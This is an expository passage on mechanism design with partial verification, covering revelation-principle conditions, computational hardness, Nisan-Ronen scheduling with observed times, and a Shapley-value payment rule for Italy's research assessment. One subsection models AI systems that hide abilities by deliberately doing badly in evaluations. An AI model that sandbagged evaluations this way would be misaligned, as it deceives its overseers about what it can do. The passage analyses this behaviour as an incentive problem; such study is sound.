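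Auletta and colleagues tried to identify exactly when the principle holds with payments, and proposed a form of the nested range condition applied to a reduced version of the network of permitted lies. In *Mechanism design with partial verification and revelation principle*, Yu (2011) showed that this was wrong and proved a correct characterisation, *strong decomposability*. In *A response to “Mechanism Design with Partial Verification and Revelation Principle”*, Auletta, Penna and colleagues (2011) accepted the correction and noted that their other results did not depend on the mistake. They added that with payments "not even" the nested range condition guarantees the principle. However, Green and Laffont's original condition does guarantee it, because the standard proof still works if each report is assigned a payment as well as an outcome.

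Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, states Yu's condition in a convenient form. Two types belong to the same group if a chain of permitted lies leads from each to the other. The revelation principle holds with payments exactly when all types in the same group have the same permitted reports. The condition fails in the shelter example because owners and people without cows can pass for each other, but only people without cows can pass for residents.

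The original proof works within a group that satisfies the condition, because all types in the group can make the same reports. Lies between groups can only go in one direction. The organiser can stop them by adding a flat payment for everyone in the group that could lie, which leaves the comparisons within that group unchanged. If agents can only hide goods, each type forms its own group. The principle then holds with payments even if agents can hide only one good.

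Kephart also considers lies that are possible but costly. In one example, a buyer wants to accept fresh or decent produce and reject rotten produce. Acceptance is worth 20 to the seller. It costs the seller 10 to make decent produce look fresh, 10 to make rotten produce look decent and 30 to make rotten produce look fresh. If the buyer accepts produce that looks decent, a seller with rotten produce will disguise it. If the buyer accepts only produce that looks fresh, a seller with decent produce will pay 10 to make it look fresh, but a seller with rotten produce will not pay 30 to do the same.

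The principle fails here because the direct lie costs 30, while the two smaller lies cost 20 in total. Kephart proves that the principle holds if payments are unrestricted and a direct lie never costs more than the same lie told in two steps. The nested range condition is the special case in which every lie costs either nothing or an infinite amount.

Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, argued that the nested range condition may be too restrictive, so they studied both truthful and untruthful mechanisms with payments. They showed that partial verification can make trade between one buyer and one seller efficient where it would otherwise fail to be. Without verification, a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite generally rules out a mechanism that always makes worthwhile trades, balances the budget and leaves neither side worse off, because the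 seller wants to overstate its cost and the buyer wants to understate its value.

A one-sided check can help, for example, when the seller must document its cost and so can hide expenses but not invent them. The mechanism sets the price at the documented cost, and the buyer accepts or refuses. The buyer cannot influence the price, and a seller who hides expenses only lowers its own price. The good is sold whenever it is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller, although the seller only breaks even. Koessler and Perez-Richet (2019), in *Evidence reading mechanisms*, give general conditions under which simple mechanisms based on evidence work for auctions and for this kind of trade, and study when evidence can replace payments.

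### Finding the untruthful mechanisms

The previous section's tests for truthfulness, with and without payments, are fast even when there are many types.

Auletta and colleagues proved that when the revelation principle fails, deciding whether any mechanism implements a given rule is NP-hard, even with one agent and two outcomes. A comparably simple test for untruthful mechanisms is therefore unlikely to exist. A method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to a large family of hard problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

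Their proof translates a logic puzzle into a set of types. The puzzle asks whether the variables in a list can be set to true or false so that every one of a list of clauses holds, where a clause is a statement such as "A is true or B is false or C is true". Each variable has two reports, one standing for the variable and the other for its negation. The mechanism attaches an outcome, T or F, to each report, which makes what the report stands for true or false. For each variable, the proof creates a type that can get its intended outcome, F, only if the mechanism attaches F to at least one of the variable's two reports. For each clause, it creates a type that can get its intended outcome, T, only if the mechanism attaches T to at least one of three such reports. A mechanism that gives every type its intended outcome therefore also solves the puzzle.

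Without payments, the problem is hard even if lies never form a cycle and each type has at most three of them. Caragiannis and colleagues later showed that it is hard even with at most two. If each type has only one possible lie, the problem can be solved quickly. With payments, the problem is trivial when lies never form a cycle, because some truthful mechanism always works, but it is NP-hard in general.

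*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* contains a similar result about finding the best mechanism rather than implementing a given rule. When the principle fails, finding the best mechanism is NP-hard even if there are only two outcomes and all types have the same preferences. The rest of that paper therefore considers only truthful mechanisms, which may rule out a better result but leaves a problem that a computer can solve.

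### Making evidence part of the outcome

Strausz argues that the revelation principle fails only because economists define outcomes too narrowly. Suppose an outcome specifies both what an agent gets and what evidence it has to show. The agency can then ask applicants how many cows they own, without checking the answers, and respond as follows:

- Applicants who say two get no aid and have to show two cows.
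- Applicants who say one get the aid, provided that the count finds no cows.
- Applicants who say none get the aid on the same condition.

Owners of one cow can now tell the truth and then hide the cow, as the agency instructs. Owners of two cows gain nothing by claiming to have one, because they cannot meet the condition.

The same approach works for any mechanism. The organiser asks for a claim and then requires the evidence that an agent of the claimed type would have shown in the original mechanism. If a liar can produce that evidence, it could have done so in the original mechanism and did not want to. If it cannot, Strausz's penalty for unsupported claims means that it never gains by lying. Any type can make any claim, so the step that failed in the standard proof is valid again.

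This requires an organiser that can insist on particular evidence. Strausz acknowledges that such insistence may be too coercive in some settings, and mentions the legal right to remain silent. For example, suppose a manager wants to give each of two types of worker the task it likes less. Each type has its own certificate, and both have a driving licence. If the manager has to assign one of the tasks to anybody who shows a licence, the type that prefers that task will show one to get it. The manager needs to be able to reject licences or penalise workers who show them. Payments usually make this possible, since the manager can attach a fine to any unwanted message.

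Kephart accepts that the principle holds in this sense but thinks it helps little in finding mechanisms. The organiser still has to work out which evidence to require from each type, which is the NP-hard part of the problem. In the cow example, the agency can conclude from Strausz's version that some truthful arrangement exists, but not that it should ask owners of one cow to show none. The redefinition resolves the conceptual puzzle but not the computational problem. Neither arises when agents can hide as much as they like.

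### AI agents that conceal what they can do

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) applies one-sided verification to AI systems that carry out tasks over time. A system may know more than its designer about its abilities, objectives and information. It can hide an ability by deliberately doing badly in an evaluation, but it cannot demonstrate an ability it lacks.

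Tian represents this with a *verification preorder*. One type ranks at least as high as another if it can substantiate every claim and pass every test that the other can, and it can then report the other type as its own. The relation is transitive, so the permitted reports satisfy the nested range condition. Tian also assumes that a higher-ranked type can send every message available to a lower-ranked one.

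Under these assumptions, a revelation principle holds for a more complicated problem than dividing goods. After reporting, the system may receive new private information and then choose an action that the designer does not observe, so it can combine a false report with whatever later actions suit it best. Tian proves that any result a designer can reach in equilibrium can also be reached with a mechanism in which the system reports truthfully and follows the recommended actions. As before, the proof uses the fact that a system that can pass for another type could also have sent the message that type would have sent.

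The assumption is natural if systems can hide any part of their abilities without detection. It would fail if evaluators noticed large drops in performance but missed small ones. A system at level 3 could then pass for level 2, and one at level 2 for level 1, but one at level 3 could not pass for level 1. A designer might want to give some permission only to systems at levels 1 and 2, but be unable to penalise a system for reporting level 2. That designer would be in the same position as the agency counting cows. If every system wanted the permission, the designer would have to give it only to systems that appeared to be at level 1 and rely on systems at level 2 to underperform.

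## How verified types enter utility and payments

In the previous two sections, checks made some false reports impossible or not worth making. A check after the allocation can also give the organiser true values for computing payments. How the organiser can use these values depends on which ones it learns and how they affect an agent's utility.

### The verifier

Greco and Scarcello model the checking body as a function v, the *verifier*, which takes the chosen allocation π and returns a list of values. If π assigns a good g to anybody, the verifier returns the value of g to every agent i, and this equals the true value:

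vᵢ(g) = tᵢ(g)

If π assigns g to nobody, vᵢ(g) is undefined.

Such a verifier never makes a mistake, but it does not detect a false value if the lie keeps the good from being allocated. Similarly, the Italian agency does not see the papers that a researcher hides from it.

Greco and Scarcello conclude that payments should not depend on the declared values of unallocated goods, a property they call *verifiability*. A rule without this property might divide the university's total score in proportion to everything each researcher claims to have written, including unsubmitted papers. Researchers could then raise their shares by overrating their work. Greco and Scarcello doubt that researchers would accept such a division even if someone found a truthful version, because it would still depend on scores the agency had not certified.

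### Three utility functions

Here tᵢ(π) is the true total value of the goods agent i receives, and d is the list of all declarations. As before, a positive payment is money the agent receives.

Nisan and Ronen (2001), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, studied machines with different owners that carry out tasks for payment. The organiser observes how long each task takes before it pays. If eᵢ(π) is the observed value to agent i, here minus the time its machine spent, then

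uᵢ = eᵢ(π) + pᵢ(d, e)

Auletta, De Prisco and colleagues (2009), in *The power of verification for one-parameter agents*, and several papers by Paolo Penna, Carmine Ventre and others use the true value, and withhold the payment from a liar:

uᵢ = tᵢ(π) + pᵢ(π, d) if no check catches i lying

uᵢ = tᵢ(π) if a check does

In the 2012 version of their article, Greco and Scarcello use the verified value and a payment that the organiser computes after verification:

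uᵢ = vᵢ(π) + pᵢ(π, d, v)

| | Value of the agent's goods | Information used for the payment | Effect of exposing a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nisan and Ronen | observed, eᵢ | declarations and observed performance | the agent may still receive a payment |
| Auletta, Penna, Ventre and others | true, tᵢ | declarations, and whether a check caught the agent | the agent loses the payment |
| Greco and Scarcello (2012) | verified, vᵢ | the other agents' declarations and verified values | none |

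The observed value eᵢ is partly the agent's choice, because a machine can work more slowly than it has to. Suppose a machine can do a task in 2 minutes, but its owner has declared 5 and makes the task last 5 minutes to hide the lie. Nisan and Ronen's formula subtracts 5 from the owner's utility for the task. The second formula subtracts 2, which would be right if the owner finished the task in 2 minutes and held back the result. The observed and true values are equal when every machine works as fast as it can.

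Greco and Scarcello's verified value always equals the true value for allocated goods, so using vᵢ(π) in the formula instead of tᵢ(π) doesn't change any number. They chose vᵢ(π) because it describes the Italian assessment better. The agency's score determines how much money a paper brings in, and a researcher who thinks a paper scored 7 deserved 8 gets no more money for it.

They acknowledge, citing Penna and Ventre, that in other settings it makes no sense for utility to depend on verified values. For example, a surveyor might value a room at 300 when it is worth 350 to the tenant. The surveyor's figure can affect the rent, but not what the room is worth to the tenant.

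In the 2014 article, Greco and Scarcello return to true valuations, and the verifier affects utility only through the payment. This version also covers the Italian case, since one can define a paper's true value as the score it would get under the agency's criteria. It suits the rest of the article too, which allows for measurement errors, because verified and true values can differ when the verifier can be wrong, and the formula then has to specify which one the agent cares about.

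### Compensation and bonus

In Nisan and Ronen's problem, an organizer must assign tasks to n machines. Each machine has its own minimum time for each task, which only the machine's owner knows. The organizer wants to minimize the *makespan*, the time at which the last machine finishes. VCG doesn't solve this problem because it maximizes the sum of the agents' values, which here means minimizing total work, and a schedule with the least total work may give nearly all of it to one machine.

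The mechanism has two phases. In the declaration phase, owners state their times and the organiser picks the schedule with the earliest finishing time according to those statements. In the execution phase, the machines do the work and the organiser observes how long each task takes. It then pays each owner the sum of two amounts:

- The *compensation* is the time the owner's machine actually spent.
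- The *bonus* is minus the finishing time of the whole schedule, calculated from this machine's actual times and the other machines' declared times.

The compensation cancels the owner's cost, so the owner's utility equals the bonus. Each owner therefore wants the schedule to finish as early as possible, given what the others declared. The organiser picks the best schedule if the owner tells the truth, and working slowly can only reduce the bonus, so telling the truth and working at full speed is a dominant strategy. The argument resembles the one for VCG, with finishing time in place of total value.

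For example, suppose there are two tasks. Machine 1 needs 2 minutes for the first and 4 for the second, and machine 2 needs 3 for each. The organiser compares four schedules:

| Task 1 | Task 2 | Finishing time if both are truthful | Finishing time if machine 1 declares (5, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| machine 1 | machine 2 | 3 | 5 |
| machine 2 | machine 1 | 4 | 4 |
| machine 1 | machine 1 | 6 | 9 |
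| machine 2 | machine 2 | 6 | 6 |

With truthful declarations, the work takes 3 minutes and each owner gets a bonus of −3. If machine 1's owner declares (5, 4), the organiser gives that machine the second task, and the work takes 4 minutes. The owner gets the 4 minutes refunded, but the bonus falls to −4, so the owner is worse off by 1.

The organiser never discovers this lie, because machine 1 lied only about the first task, which it did not carry out. A rule that only withheld payment from exposed liars would still have paid machine 1. The bonus deters the lie because its size depends on the schedule that the lie produces.

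Lies in the other direction reduce the bonus more. If the owner declares (1, 1), machine 1 gets both tasks and takes 6 minutes to do them, so the bonus falls to −6. Slow work can also reduce the bonus. If machine 1 takes 5 minutes over the first task, the bonus is −5. Taking 3 minutes doesn't reduce it, because machine 2 needs 3 minutes anyway, but it would if machine 2 had declared a shorter time.

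The organiser needs the observed times to calculate the compensation. If it refunded declared times, the owner of machine 1 could declare (3, 4). The schedule would not change, but the owner would receive 3 for 2 minutes of work.

### Participation, budgets and computing time

A truthful owner in the example has a utility of −3 and would rather stay out. Nisan and Ronen correct this by adding to each owner's bonus the finishing time the other machines could achieve alone, according to their owners' declarations. Either machine alone would take 6 minutes, so each bonus becomes 6 − 3 = 3. If the first owner lies and declares (5, 4), that owner's bonus is 6 − 4 = 2, which is still 1 less than for telling the truth.

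The organiser now pays 5 to the first owner and 6 to the second for 5 minutes of work in total. The payments don't balance, but the bonuses can be much smaller. Nisan and Ronen prove that any strictly increasing function of this bonus gives the same incentives. In the example, the organiser could pay a hundredth of it, 0.03 for the truth and 0.02 for the lie. In general, if an organiser can spend b on compensation, then for any extra amount h, however small, some truthful mechanism spends at most b + h and finishes at least as early as any mechanism with a budget of b. The proof assumes that owners care about arbitrarily small differences, but such small bonuses might not outweigh the effort of working out their true times.

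The mechanism also has to find the best schedule, which takes exponential time in general. If it instead uses a fast algorithm that finds a good schedule, it is no longer truthful. Suppose the algorithm always returns a schedule that takes less than twice the shortest possible time, but picks the 4-minute schedule when both owners are truthful. The owner of machine 1 can declare a very long time for the second task. The algorithm must then pick the 3-minute schedule, since the next best takes 6 minutes, and the owner's bonus rises by 1. The organiser cannot detect this lie, because machine 1 never does the second task.

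Nisan and Ronen avoided this problem for cases where the number of machines is fixed and all times lie between known limits. The organiser rounds the times up to multiples of a small unit and finds the best schedule for the rounded times. It refunds each machine's exact time but calculates the bonus from the rounded times. The bonus then depends on the same quantity that the algorithm minimizes, so telling the truth is again a dominant strategy. For any fixed ε > 0, the mechanism runs in polynomial time and its schedule finishes within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimum.

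### Scheduling without verification

If the organiser cannot observe the work, it can hold a separate Vickrey auction for each task. The machine that declares the shortest time gets the task and is paid an amount equal to the second-shortest declared time. This mechanism is truthful and minimises total work, but with n machines it can take up to n times as long as the best schedule. For example, if there are n tasks that each take about a minute on any machine, and one machine is slightly faster at all of them, that machine gets every task and works for about n minutes. Splitting the tasks among all n machines would have taken about one minute.

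Nisan and Ronen proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a finishing time less than twice the optimum. Suppose two machines each need a minute for any of four tasks, and a truthful mechanism gives each machine two. Now let machine 1 become almost instantaneous at its own two tasks and very slightly slower at the others. As long as machine 2's declaration stays the same, the mechanism in effect offers machine 1 a fixed price for each set of tasks. Machine 1's original set was already at least as profitable as any other and is now strictly the most profitable, so it must get the same two tasks. Machine 2 still works for 2 minutes, although moving one of its tasks to machine 1 would reduce the finishing time to about 1. A similar argument covers uneven splits.

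Compensation and bonus payments would let the organiser move the task. The organiser would reimburse machine 1's owner for the extra minute and pay a larger bonus for the earlier finish.

Nisan and Ronen conjectured that the limit without verification was n, which would make the separate auctions the best possible in the worst case. Over the next two decades, researchers raised the lower bound only to 2.41, 2.61, 2.75 and then 3. *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2020) gave the first bound that grows with the number of machines, 1 + √(n − 1). Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács proved the full conjecture in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023).

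Their proof constructs a bad case for every deterministic truthful mechanism. There are n − 1 tasks, each of which only a central machine and one other machine, a different one for each task, can do in a reasonable time. Each of the other machines needs about z minutes for its task. One can choose the times so that the mechanism gives all these tasks to the central machine, which needs at least about (n − 1)z minutes for them. A further task of z minutes that only the central machine can do raises its total to about nz minutes. If each of the other machines did its own task instead, everything would be finished in about z minutes.

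Randomization improves the best possible guarantee by a factor of about two. *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) proves that no randomized mechanism can guarantee an expected finishing time below (n + 1)/2 times the optimum, even if truth-telling only has to maximize each owner's expected utility. An earlier mechanism by Lu and Yu achieves (n + 5)/2 times the optimum, so little room for improvement remains.

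These lower bounds hold even with unlimited computing time, so the loss they describe comes only from requiring truthfulness. Nisan and Ronen's mechanism reaches the optimum when it can observe the times, which lowers the guaranteed factor for a hundred machines from 100 to 1.

### Plans that fail because somebody overclaimed

In the scheduling problem, every machine can eventually do every task, but in other problems an agent may promise something it cannot do at all. Zhang and de Weerdt, in *Creating incentives to prevent execution failures*, show that VCG then deters agents from hiding abilities but not from claiming abilities they lack. Hiding an ability has the same effect as declaring an infinite cost for using it, and VCG already deters lies about costs.

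Overclaiming is different because VCG pays agents for benefits that may never occur. Suppose the first agent has a two-step project worth 10 to it but can do only the first step. That step also completes a project worth 6 to the second agent. Neither step costs anything. If the second agent falsely claims that it can do the second step, VCG counts a gain of 10 for the first agent and pays the second agent 10 more than it otherwise would. The second step never happens, but the second agent still gets its 6 and keeps the extra 10. The gain from such a lie has no upper limit because it grows with the value of the first agent's project.

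Zhang and de Weerdt prove that if the other agents are truthful, an agent can gain by overclaiming under VCG only if the resulting plan cannot be carried out, which makes the lie easy to expose. They therefore add deposits, which agents lose if they cause a failure, and compensation for the victims. Paying only after the work is done would not be enough, because an agent that owes money could leave before paying, and others might already have spent money on the failed plan.

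With these additions, telling the truth is a dominant strategy exactly when the organiser can verify every agent during execution. Otherwise, it is only an equilibrium, so it is guaranteed to be an agent's best strategy only if the others are truthful. Payments deter hiding, and execution exposes overclaiming. These two problems were also handled separately in the aid example, where applicants had to show the goods they claimed.

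### Agents with one private number

A *one-parameter* agent's private information is a single number, such as the minutes its machine needs per unit of work. Without verification, payments can make an allocation rule truthful only if a machine never gets more work by declaring itself slower. Auletta and colleagues prove that a much weaker condition is enough with verification. This makes mechanisms easier to build, and they prove that the resulting mechanisms are better for several optimization problems.

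For example, suppose an algorithm gives a machine 5 units of work if it needs 1 minute per unit and 8 units if it needs 2. The fast machine's work takes 5 minutes and the slow machine's takes 16. The organiser has to pay the slow machine's owner at least 16, or the owner will stay out. A fast machine's owner who claimed it was slow would then receive 16 for 8 minutes of work and gain 8, so the organiser has to pay at least 13 for the fast machine's own 5 minutes of work. But a slow machine's owner who claimed it was fast would receive that 13 for 10 minutes of work and gain 3. With verification, the organiser sees that the work took 10 minutes instead of 5 and withholds the 13.

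Suppose the organiser withholds payment from any machine that takes longer than declared, and there are finitely many possible speeds. A slow machine can then pass for a faster one only if the faster one gets no work, because then the organiser has nothing to observe. The cycle condition therefore implies that payments can make the rule truthful, without leaving any truthful owner worse off, exactly when a machine that gets no work would also get none if it were slower. Among machines that do get work, the amount can vary with declared speed in any way.

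Verification offers a smaller advantage for the finishing-time problem when machines differ only in speed. Christodoulou and colleagues note that truthful mechanisms without verification can already find the best schedule in that case if computing time is unlimited, and that fast ones can get as close to it as desired. *Fast payment schemes for truthful mechanisms with verification* (Ferrante, Parlato and colleagues, 2009) studies payments for one-parameter agents whose work the organiser can verify.

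### Agents that pay each other to lie

Under a truthful mechanism, no agent gains by lying alone, but agents may still gain by lying for each other. In the two-machine example with the original bonus, suppose the owner of machine 2 declares 1 minute for the second task instead of 3. The schedule stays the same, and so does this owner's bonus, which depends on the actual 3 minutes. But the other owner's bonus depends on the declared 1 minute, so it rises from −3 to −2, and the two owners can share the gain.

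Penna and Ventre (2014), in *Optimal collusion-resistant mechanisms with verification*, call a mechanism *collusion-resistant* if truth-telling remains a dominant strategy even when agents can form any coalition and pay each other. Only impossibility results were known for such mechanisms without verification, and Penna and Ventre gave the first general construction with verification. According to *On Scheduling Mechanisms Beyond the Worst Case* (2022), this construction returns optimal solutions for a wide class of problems, including scheduling.

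The example suggests that verification helps because the organiser can see that machine 2 took 3 minutes over a task declared at 1, and can punish the owner who did the favour. Suppose the organiser adds a large fixed amount to every payment and withholds the whole payment from any owner whose machine takes longer than declared. If no machine in a coalition runs over its declared time, no member's bonus can exceed what it would be under the best schedule, so the coalition gains nothing. If a machine does run over, its owner loses the fixed amount, which the organiser can make larger than the coalition's possible gain as long as the finishing times have a known upper limit.

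The adjustment that made participation worthwhile would not work here, because it adds the time the other machine would need alone, which depends on the other owner's declarations. If the owner of machine 2 falsely declares (6, 3), the schedule stays the same, but machine 2 alone would seem to need 9 minutes instead of 6, so the first owner's bonus rises from 3 to 6. Nobody discovers the lie about the first task because machine 2 never does that task.

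### Whose values the verifier learns

After the two machines finish, Nisan and Ronen's organiser knows that machine 1 needed 2 minutes for the first task and machine 2 needed 3 for the second, but not how long either would have needed for the other's task. Greco and Scarcello call this *agent-centric* verification, because it reveals each agent's values only for the goods that agent received. Their own verification is *good-centric*, because it reveals every agent's value for each good that somebody received.

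In the scheduling example, a good-centric verifier would learn all four times, since some machine has to do each task. It would detect that the declaration of (5, 4) was false even though machine 2 did the first task. In the eight-paper example, it would still learn nothing about the two papers that the university didn't submit.

Good-centric verification requires values to depend on things that a verifier can measure. In the 2014 article, Greco and Scarcello assume that a publicly known formula gives the value of a good to an agent from a property of the good and a property of the agent. If these properties were the size of a task and the speed of a machine, the organiser could time each machine on one task of known size and calculate its time for any other. The times in the scheduling example do not fit such a formula, because machine 1 takes twice as long over the second task as over the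 first, while machine 2 takes equally long over both, so the organiser would have to run both tasks on both machines.

The two forms of verification give the same information if a good has the same value to everybody who can use it. This holds in the Italian assessment, where the agency gives each paper one score for all its authors. It would not hold if a separate panel judged a joint paper for each author's field, as Greco and Scarcello suggest for interdisciplinary work.

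The extra information matters when payments depend on what agents could have achieved without each other. For example, to calculate how much the second researcher adds, the university needs to know that the first could have earned 26 alone, from papers 1, 4 and 5. If paper 5 went to the second researcher, a good-centric verifier would still certify its value to the first. With an agent-centric verifier, the university would have to rely on the first researcher's unverified report of that value.

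Greco and Scarcello consider this difference crucial to escaping the impossibility theorems without punishing anyone. They also prove that the missing papers never matter for such comparisons. If the overall allocation is optimal, any group of agents could do as well with the allocated goods alone as with all of them. Greco and Scarcello's payment rule, which is based on the Shapley value, relies on this result.

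## A payment rule that shares value fairly without punishing lies

Greco and Scarcello use the values of allocated goods to calculate what every group of agents could have achieved on its own, and base each agent's payment on these totals. When agents report truthfully, the allocation is the best possible and the payments balance. Reporting truthfully is also a dominant strategy. The Green-Laffont theorem rules out this combination of properties without verification. The rule never penalises an agent because a declared value differs from the verified one.

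### The Italian research assessment

The rule grew out of the assessment behind the eight-paper example. Italy's national evaluation agency, ANVUR, launched the assessment in 2012. It planned to score departments as well as whole universities, and to judge universities by their recent hires. These uses require dividing a university's total among its researchers, but the agency did not specify how. Most researchers assumed they would get credit for the papers assigned to them.

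Greco (2016), in *Mechanisms with Verification and Fair Allocation Problems*, reports that researchers responded by rating only the minimum number of papers required, normally three, which implicitly undervalued the rest. Co-authors agreed among themselves who would submit which paper, and settled conflicts strategically or by rank.

A university can easily check who wrote any paper, although the agency scores only the submitted ones. In the 2012 version of their article, Greco and Scarcello set each paper's value at −1 for anyone who did not write it, so the university has no reason to assign a paper to a non-author.

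Greco and Scarcello considered giving a score of zero to every researcher whose ratings differed from the agency's, but thought researchers would never accept it. The agency's peer reviewers could override a score based on journals and citations, so an honest author could easily get a rating wrong. Some researchers had already said they would boycott the assessment because they disagreed with its criteria. Penalizing professors for their opinions of their own papers would require proof of bad faith and lead to many disputes.

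They therefore require *no punishment*, meaning that an agent's payment does not depend on any gap between its declared and verified values. A declaration can still affect the payment by changing which goods the mechanism allocates.

### The payment rule

The university collects the ratings and chooses the allocation π with the highest declared total. After the agency has scored the submitted papers, the university calculates each agent i's payment as follows:

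1. Replace i's declared values with its verified values, and keep the other agents' declared values.
2. For each group C that includes i, find the highest total B(C) that its members could reach using only the goods allocated in π.
3. Find the highest total that the rest of the group could reach without i, again using only those goods. The difference, mᵢ(C) = B(C) − B(C without i), is i's marginal contribution to C.
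4. Take a weighted average of these contributions, where n is the number of agents and |C| the size of the group:

ξᵢ = Σ [(n − |C|)! (|C| − 1)! / n!] · mᵢ(C), summed over all groups C that include i

5. Pay agent i the amount pᵢ = ξᵢ − vᵢ(π), where vᵢ(π) is the verified value of the goods it received.

The weight of a group C is the probability that i completes it when all agents join one by one in a random order. If all reports are truthful, ξᵢ is therefore i's Shapley value.

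Because verified and true values agree on allocated goods, the agent's utility is

uᵢ = tᵢ(π) + ξᵢ − vᵢ(π) = ξᵢ

This is Nisan and Ronen's compensation and bonus rule with the sign of the compensation reversed, because goods are a benefit rather than a cost. In effect, each agent pays the value of its goods and receives ξᵢ instead, so it doesn't matter to the agent which goods it gets.

In the eight-paper example, either researcher could reach 26 alone, and together they reach 51. There are two orders of joining:

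| Order | First researcher adds | Second researcher adds |
|---|---|---|
| first, then second | 26 | 25 |
| second, then first | 25 | 26 |
| average | 25.5 | 25.5 |

If the university assigns the first researcher papers worth 25 and the second papers worth 26, the first receives 0.5 and the second pays 0.5. If it picks the other optimal allocation, the payments swap. Either way, both researchers end with 25.5 and the university keeps nothing, whereas under VCG it kept 1.

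The first researcher no longer gains by hiding papers 2 and 3. With the original numbers, the researcher gets papers worth 26 and pays 0.5, which leaves 25.5, the same as telling the truth. In the variant where paper 7 is worth 6, the best total is 50 and truth gives each researcher 25. If the first researcher hides the two papers, the submitted papers are worth only 49. The researcher then contributes 26 when joining first and 49 − 26 = 23 when joining second, an average of 24.5, so the researcher gets papers worth 26 and pays 1.5. Even though nobody discovers the lie, the researcher ends up 0.5 worse off, which is half of the university's loss of 1.

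A researcher does not benefit from claiming somebody else's paper, even if the university does not check authorship before submitting. Suppose that, in the same variant, the first researcher claims to have written paper 7 and rates it at 9. The university submits it in place of a paper worth 7, so the submitted papers are again worth 49 at most. The calculation uses the first researcher's verified value for paper 7, which is −1, so the claim adds nothing to that researcher's contributions and the result is 24.5 instead of 25. Although the payment rule removes the researcher's reason to lie, the university should still check authorship first, because it may be unable to count a paper submitted under the wrong name.

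### Why truth is a dominant strategy

The proof has two steps. The first shows that any group can do as well with the goods in an optimal allocation as with all goods, as mentioned at the end of the previous section. Greco and Scarcello prove this by following chains of swaps between two allocations, and their argument can be shortened.

We treat a researcher who can submit three papers as three places to fill. Suppose π is an optimal allocation for everybody, and a smaller group's best allocation, λ, uses a paper x that π leaves out. We start at the place x fills in λ and look at which paper π puts there. If λ uses that paper in a different place, we move to that place and again look at which paper π puts there. We continue until we reach a place that π leaves empty or a paper that λ does not use. Every place in this chain belongs to a member of the group, because λ fills it.

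The two allocations can now swap the contents of these places and both remain possible. Since π was optimal, λ's papers in these places cannot be worth more in total than π's. The group therefore loses nothing by taking π's papers there, and it no longer uses x. The same procedure removes any other paper that π leaves out.

For the second step, fix the other agents' declarations and consider any group C that includes agent i. Its marginal contribution is the difference between two totals:

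- *The total without i.* The mechanism always picks an allocation that is optimal for the declared values. By the first step, the rest of the group can do as well with the allocated goods as with all goods. Their total depends only on their own declarations, so i cannot change it.
- *The total with i.* If i is truthful, the allocation is optimal for the values used in the calculation, and the group again does as well as it could with all goods. If i lies, the group can use only the goods that the mechanism allocated because of the lie, and i's share of the total still counts at verified values. The group cannot do better with some of the goods than with all of them.

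Reporting truthfully therefore maximizes i's marginal contribution to every group. Since i's utility is an average of these contributions, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

### What the averaging adds

The proof works for each group separately, so it holds for any nonnegative weights that do not depend on the reports. Greco and Scarcello note that truthfulness alone does not require the Shapley value.

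For example, if the university counted only the group of all agents, each researcher would get the total minus what the other could reach alone. This is the VCG result of 25 each, which leaves 1 undistributed. If it counted only groups of one, each researcher would get 26, which is 1 more than there is to distribute.

Adding the agents to a group one at a time solves this problem. Each agent's contribution is the change in the group's total when that agent joins, so in any single order the contributions add up to the total for all agents. The utilities then add up to the value of the allocated goods, so the payments sum to zero. One fixed order would balance the budget, but the researcher the university put first would get 26 and the other 25. Averaging over all orders gives both researchers the same amount.

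This is possible because the values are checked. Under VCG, hᵢ cannot depend on agent i's own report, which prevents the payments from balancing. Here, one part of the first researcher's utility is half of what that researcher could earn alone, which depends on the researcher's own papers. Researchers could inflate this figure if nobody checked it.

The rule uses the other agents' declared values, even though their verified values are also available, because truth would no longer be a dominant strategy if it used verified values for everyone. In the variant, suppose the second researcher rates paper 7 at 7.5 instead of 6. If the first researcher is truthful, the university submits paper 7, and the submitted papers are really worth 49. Dividing the verified total equally would give each researcher 24.5. But the first researcher could rate papers 2 and 3 at 7.8 instead of 7, which would keep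 paper 7 out, raise the verified total to 50 and give each researcher 25.

Under Greco and Scarcello's rule, the first researcher gets 25.25 for telling the truth and 25 for this lie, because the calculation treats paper 7 as worth 7.5. The second researcher gets only 24.5, so the overrating still hurts the person responsible. But the utilities now add up to 49.75 and the papers are worth only 49, so the university has to cover the difference. The payments are guaranteed to balance only if everybody is truthful.

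### Fairness and its limits

When agents are truthful, the rule has several other properties:

- *Equal treatment*: agents with the same values and the same limit on goods get the same utility.
- *Marginality*: every group of agents gets at least the amount by which the total would fall without it, and at most what it could reach alone. A department therefore cannot argue that it receives less than it adds to its university.
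- *Individual optimality*: under the same payment rule, no other allocation would give any agent more. All optimal allocations therefore give each agent the same utility.

Many simpler rules fail the last test. *Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (Lupia, Mendicelli and colleagues, 2017) considers giving each researcher the average score of the submitted papers they wrote. In its example, one researcher gets about 7.7 under one optimal selection and 8.5 under another.

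They also found problems with the rules the agency used for 2011–2014, when universities submitted two papers per author. The agency credited departments and recent hires with the papers assigned to them, so their scores depended on an arbitrary choice between equally good selections. For members of PhD committees, it counted each person's best papers among all those submitted, regardless of assignment. In the eight-paper example, this second rule would give each researcher 26, because it counts the joint papers twice.

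Greco and Scarcello point out that individual optimality implies Pareto efficiency and envy-freeness. Their definition of envy-freeness is weaker than the usual one, under which no agent would want to swap both goods and money with another. Theirs requires only that no agent would prefer an allocation in which it received some of another agent's goods and payments were recalculated. Suppose two researchers co-wrote a paper worth 10 and a third wrote nothing. One co-author takes the paper and pays 5, and the other receives 5, so each ends with 5. The third researcher ends with nothing and would gladly swap with the co-author who received the 5. Whether this is unfair depends on whether one thinks people should be paid for what they contribute.

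Greco and Scarcello prove individual rationality only when no value is negative. Their model gives every agent at least one good, so an agent who values every good negatively could lower a group's total and end up with a negative share.

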